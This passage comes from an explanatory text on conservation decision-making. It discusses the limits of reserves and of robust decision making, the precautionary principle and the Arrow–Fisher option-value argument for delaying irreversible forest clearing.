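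Protecting land keeps whole ecosystems going, including species that nobody has described. Its main weakness is that reserves last only as long as somebody enforces the rules, and a warming climate can push animals out of them. A reserve may also move land clearing elsewhere. Some governments have forced people off their land to create reserves.

Robust decision making has weaknesses too. Its result can change if analysts add a case or choose a different standard for what is acceptable. Giving every case equal attention may also lead people to spend a lot guarding against a very unlikely one.

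### Giving weight to irreversible loss

The precautionary principle is based on the fact that some losses are permanent. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a more exact reason for caution in 1974. Suppose clearing a forest for a factory is worth 10 units today. In ten years, people will find out whether the forest is worth 16 units or nothing, perhaps because they will know whether industry can move into space. If they wait and the forest turns out to be worth nothing, they can still build the factory, but the delay reduces its value to 9.

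If *p* is the chance that the forest proves valuable, waiting is better than clearing it now when:

16*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 10

That is true whenever *p* is more than one in seven, or about 14%. If people had to make a final decision today, keeping the forest would make sense only if *p* were above 62.5%. Two people who put the chance at 20% and 70% would disagree on that decision, but both would agree to wait.

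The argument supports waiting only if people expect to learn something useful and the delay does little harm. Critics of the precautionary principle, such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, point out that precautions carry risks too. Protecting a sunny plain could push solar farms into a forest or keep a coal plant running for longer. Slowing AGI might delay technology that would save species, some of which could die out in the meantime.

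For the fund's decision, precaution supports protecting the places whose loss would be hardest to reverse, such as old forests and islands with species found nowhere else. Governments could still decide to build there later. Precaution also supports collecting samples early from species whose habitat nobody expects to save, because a seed bank costs far less than a reserve and seeds must be collected before a plant goes extinct.
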